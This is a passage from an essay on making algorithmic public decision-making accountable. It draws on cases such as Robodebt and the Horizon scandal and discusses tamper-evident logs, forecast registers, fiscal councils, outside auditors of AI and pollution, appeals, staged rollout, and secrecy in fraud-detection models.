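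Lawyers in the responsible department advised in 2014 that this method did not comply with the law. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled against it in individual cases. The government accepted each ruling and did not appeal to the higher level, where decisions were public, so it could go on using the method against everyone else. More than 400,000 people received unlawful demands. A royal commission found in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

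People had a right to challenge Robodebt's arithmetic and did not need a better explanation of it. Some of them won, but their wins did not change the rule.

### Proof that the announced rule was the one applied

A tamper-evident log lets outsiders detect whether somebody has changed a record after the fact. It uses a hash function, a procedure that turns any file into a short fingerprint, in such a way that nobody knows how to find two files with the same one. Each entry's fingerprint also covers the previous fingerprint:

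fingerprint(n) = H(entry n, fingerprint(n − 1))

Changing entry 40 in the log changes every fingerprint from the fortieth on. The operator could recalculate them all, but the new ones would not match if somebody outside already held a copy of the latest fingerprint. If each post office had kept its own fingerprint every night, Fujitsu's staff could not have altered past accounts without leaving evidence. The log would not have caught the Dalmellington bug, though, because the three extra entries were already false when the program made them.

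Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, show how an agency could prove that it applied the same rule to everyone while keeping the rule secret. The agency first publishes a commitment, which is a fingerprint computed from the rule and a secret random number. The commitment prevents the agency from substituting another rule later, and the random number prevents outsiders from checking guesses about the rule against the fingerprint. For each decision, the agency then publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed rule gives this result for this person's data, without revealing the rule or the data.

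A simple example shows how such a proof can work. A colour-blind man holds a red ball and a green one, which look identical to him, and a friend wants to prove that they differ without telling him which is which. He puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them to her again and asks whether he swapped them. They repeat this 20 times. If the balls were the same, she could only guess, and her chance of being right every time would be 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. The proofs an agency would use are much more elaborate, but they also leave a liar with a negligible chance of success.

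Commitments can also make a lottery trustworthy, which matters if a ministry chooses between policies partly at random. Suppose policy B should win one time in a hundred. The ministry seals a number from 0 to 99, say 37, and an outsider then announces another, say 85. They add the numbers and keep the last two digits. B wins only if the result is 00, so here, with 22, A wins. Neither side can steer the result alone, and a minister could only redraw in public.

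All of this establishes that an agency followed its rule. Robodebt would have passed perfectly, with a valid proof attached to every unlawful debt.

### Forecasts on the record

A ministry can publish its forecast before it decides, and somebody else can grade it afterwards. For this to work, the forecast has to state a quantity, a date, a probability or range, and the policy it assumes. Grading catches overconfidence and hindsight bias without anyone having to inspect the model. In *How AI can transform policymaking*, Laura Gilbert (2026) describes the alternative, which she saw as a data scientist in government. Policymakers who feared a bad result sometimes chose measures whose effects were so distant or diluted that nobody could tell whether they had worked until those responsible had moved on.

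The register has to include every sealed forecast. Five yes-or-no questions have 32 possible sets of answers, so a consultancy could seal all 32 and later open only the one that turned out to be right. Publishing the number of sealed forecasts prevents this. The register still can't show what would have happened under a policy that nobody adopted.

Ministers also have a reason to prefer flattering forecasts. Jeffrey Frankel's *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (2011) compared official forecasts from 33 countries with what happened. On average, governments overestimated their budget balance by 0.2 per cent of GDP one year ahead, 0.8 per cent two years ahead and 1.5 per cent three years ahead.

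Many countries have responded by giving the forecasts to a fiscal council, a public body independent of the finance ministry. Britain's is the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), founded in 2010. Ministers still make the decisions, but the OBR forecasts the economy and the public finances, examines the Treasury's cost estimates for each measure, and publishes regular assessments of its own errors.

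Independence frees the OBR from the electoral motive to skew its forecasts, but it can still share other forecasters' mistaken assumptions. For years it forecast that productivity growth would recover much more than it did, as many other economists did. It also has to take the government's stated policies as given, so for more than a decade its forecasts included rises in fuel duty that successive chancellors announced and then cancelled.

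The law forbids the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility to consider the effects of alternative policies. That keeps it out of politics, but it also means that nobody independent routinely forecasts the effects of the options a chancellor rejects, so voters cannot compare them.

A government can also bypass the forecaster. In September 2022 the chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced £45 billion of tax cuts without an OBR forecast, and the price of government debt fell sharply. A 2024 law now allows the OBR to publish its assessment of very large measures even if the chancellor doesn't ask for one. Nobody had resigned over the OBR's productivity forecasts, but its chairman resigned in December 2025 because his office had accidentally made its forecast available before the budget speech.

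### Outside auditors

An auditor needs access to the system and independence from its owner. The amount of access needed depends on the fault. An auditor can tell from results alone that a program rates one group more harshly than another, as ProPublica's journalists did with COMPAS. An auditor would need the transaction records to find the Dalmellington bug, and the supplier's error reports and emails to find out who knew about it. Internal checks such as those in the Aqua Book can find many of the same problems earlier, but only if the department wants to find them.

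The Post Office hired a firm of forensic accountants, Second Sight, as outside investigators, but dismissed it in 2015 while the dispute was still going on. Auditors are not fully independent if the organisation they audit can dismiss them when it dislikes their findings.

Audits of the most capable AI systems are still mostly promises. An Illinois law will require annual audits from 2028. On 29 September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and NDTV Profit reported that it is not legally enforceable. Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same.

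Embedded evaluators could see far more than outsiders who only receive a finished model, including problems that appear during training. The pledges will be worth much less if the company chooses the evaluators, pays them and decides what they may publish. The British government has not committed to an AI bill or a statutory oversight body, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. It does plan an independent body with powers to enforce standards for facial recognition and similar technology.

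### Appeals

The person affected by a decision often has information that the system lacks. The Australian student, for example, knew when she had worked. An appeal is an easy way to bring in that information, since she only has to show that the system's answer is wrong in her own case.

Most people do not appeal. If 10,000 people receive a wrong demand for payment and 2 per cent of them challenge it, an agency can concede all 200 cases and keep the money from the other 9,800. Appeals can correct the system only if a finding that a shared rule is faulty reopens every case decided under it. Appeals also do little to check policy forecasts, because a patient can show that postponing her operation harmed her, but not that the policy caused more deaths than it prevented.

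The burden of proof should probably fall on whoever can get the evidence most easily, which in Horizon's case was the Post Office. Successive British ministers have objected, in statements recorded by Parallel Parliament, that nearly every prosecution uses computer evidence, so a general duty to prove its reliability would overload the courts. This is a serious objection to restoring the 1984 rule as it stood, which could now cover every text message, but a much weaker one to a narrower duty. The government's own review proposed separating evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's balances, from evidence that a device only records, such as emails and photographs.

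PROBabLE Futures (2025), a British research project on AI in law enforcement, suggests that scrutiny should increase with a system's complexity, from fixed rules up to machine learning. American judges have been considering a similar approach in a draft rule of evidence. Machine output offered without an expert witness would have to meet the standards that apply to experts, including reliable methods reliably applied to the facts, but simple instruments such as thermometers would be exempt. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that critics feared the rule would cover routine evidence such as location data and favour whichever side could pay for experts. In June 2026 the responsible committee sent the rule back for revision.

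If the ministry is right that disclosure was the real failure in the Horizon cases, then how prosecutors search their files matters as much as any presumption. The Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* says that an average fraud case now involves over four million documents, and proposes letting police use AI to review and summarise them. No officer could read that many, so it is hard to avoid using a tool of this kind. Mondaq's *Disclosure's Black Box* objects that some serious failures happened because people had the material and did not recognise its significance, and that a defendant may find it hard to learn why a program rejected a document. Having people read a random sample of the rejected documents would give some idea of how much the program misses, but the sample could easily leave out a single crucial email.

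### Acting in stages

When nobody can check a forecast beforehand, a government can still limit how much it risks on it. Britain's Ministry of Justice did the opposite in 2014 with a £3.7 billion reform of probation, the supervision of offenders outside prison. According to Gilbert, the ministry quickly handed low- and medium-risk cases to 21 private companies, paid by results, without running a pilot. It forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefits. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but the number of new offences per reoffender rose by 22 per cent. Ending the contracts early cost another £467 million.

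A government that looked only at the share of offenders who reoffend could mistake a rise in offences for progress. Suppose that 50 of every 100 offenders used to reoffend, four times each, for a total of 200 offences. If 48 now reoffend and each commits 22 per cent more offences, the total is about 234.

Staging is not free, because it also delays good policies. Suppose a reform has an 80 per cent chance of gaining £200 million in its first year and a 20 per cent chance of losing £1 billion. A national launch has an expected first-year result of

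0.8 × 200 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −40

or a loss of £40 million. Starting with a twentieth of the country reduces the expected loss to £2 million, and if the first year shows which case is true, the government can then expand the reform or drop it. If the chance of failure were only 10 per cent, the national launch would have an expected gain of £80 million and the small start only £4 million, so caution would cost £76 million. It might still be worth paying if the damage from a failure could not be undone.

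The example assumes that a year is long enough to see whether a stage has worked. Gilbert points out that reoffending data take two years to arrive, so a probation reform that expanded every year would be two stages ahead of its own results. The government also has to be able to stop, which is a reason to keep contracts short, and it has to say beforehand which result would make it stop. Otherwise a minister who has announced a reform will usually find a reason to continue. A harm that is long delayed, or that appears only when everyone takes part, can still go undetected at every stage.

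### Good decisions that nobody can follow

*The Threat of Algocracy* (Danaher, 2016) argues that relying on an opaque system to make public decisions threatens their legitimacy, even if these arrangements work and the system gives a country better policies than its ministers would have chosen. Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean a system of public decision-making that algorithms organise and constrain. He argues that a legitimate procedure must let people take part in it and understand it, and that relying on such algorithms reduces both. He separates the worry that officials may hide how the system works from the worry that nobody may be able to understand it anyway, and disclosure would address only the first. He considers ways to resist algocracy or adapt to it, including human review and enhancing people's own abilities, but doubts that any of them will be enough.

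One reply is that citizens already live under decisions they can't follow. Few voters could reconstruct how a central bank sets interest rates or how a regulator approves a vaccine. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that relying on experts can be more rational than thinking for oneself. If relying on experts is compatible with democracy, it isn't clear why relying on a program should be different.

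A program that no expert can explain is harder to hold accountable than a central bank's economists, but the difference is one of degree. Voters can't follow the economists' work, but other economists can, and they can dispute it publicly in terms that voters partly understand. When no expert can say why a program recommends one policy over another, experts have less to debate. But critics can still dispute the program's inputs, record and purpose, and Parliament can still forbid its use. Danaher's argument seems strongest where the program also sets the goals, and weakest where it supplies one forecast among several to people whom voters can remove. A person facing punishment or the loss of benefits has a stronger claim to an explanation than voters in general, because she needs it to contest the decision.

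Being able to follow a procedure is in any case not sufficient. Anyone could follow Robodebt.

### Who audits the auditors

Each new layer of oversight raises the question of who checks it. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms in India* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), gives an unusually clear answer. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had technicians repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for being accurate.

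Under the ordinary system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Under the new rules, they were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each change contributed.

Only a few measurements need to be repeated. If somebody rechecks one audit in ten at random, an auditor who falsifies 20 audits has an 88 per cent chance of being caught. Nobody needs to check the rechecker if the factory, the auditor and the regulator can each take the same reading themselves, as they can with pollution. Auditors of a thirty-year forecast have no such reading to repeat, so they can only check how the forecasters worked.

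### What has to stay secret

Organisations that look for fraud or attacks say that openness would help the people they are trying to catch. In 2026 Britain's Department for Work and Pensions was testing a machine-learning model that chooses which claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, to review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that staff make all payment decisions, and that the department keeps some of the model's criteria confidential to protect the benefit system. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, says that earlier tools disproportionately flagged older, disabled and non-British claimants, and that only 21 per cent of reviews find a payment error.

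Having staff decide gives claimants some protection, though automation bias may weaken it, and it doesn't spare the other 79 per cent from a review. The 21 per cent figure alone is weak evidence of how well the department selects claims. Selection would have tripled the hit rate if 7 per cent of randomly chosen claims contained an error, but made no difference if 21 per cent did. The department could measure the rate among random claims by reviewing a random sample alongside the model's choices. It could also use the sample to learn which errors the model misses, and whether the model selects some groups more often than their actual errors justify.

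Publishing those results would not help a fraudster avoid a review, so the case for secrecy does not apply to them. The case is stronger for criteria that people can get around. Someone who learns that savings above a particular figure trigger a review can move the money elsewhere. But people cannot change their age, so if the model used age, keeping that secret would mainly protect the department from challenge.

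The department could show the full criteria to an auditor it does not appoint, commit to them cryptographically so that it can't change them unnoticed, and publish them once they are no longer in use. Claimants would still have to trust the auditor, and a claimant under review would need to be told at least enough of the reason to answer it. A security agency would have a better case for keeping even old criteria secret, since they might reveal a source, and a global monitoring system like the one Bostrom sketched would raise that problem everywhere.
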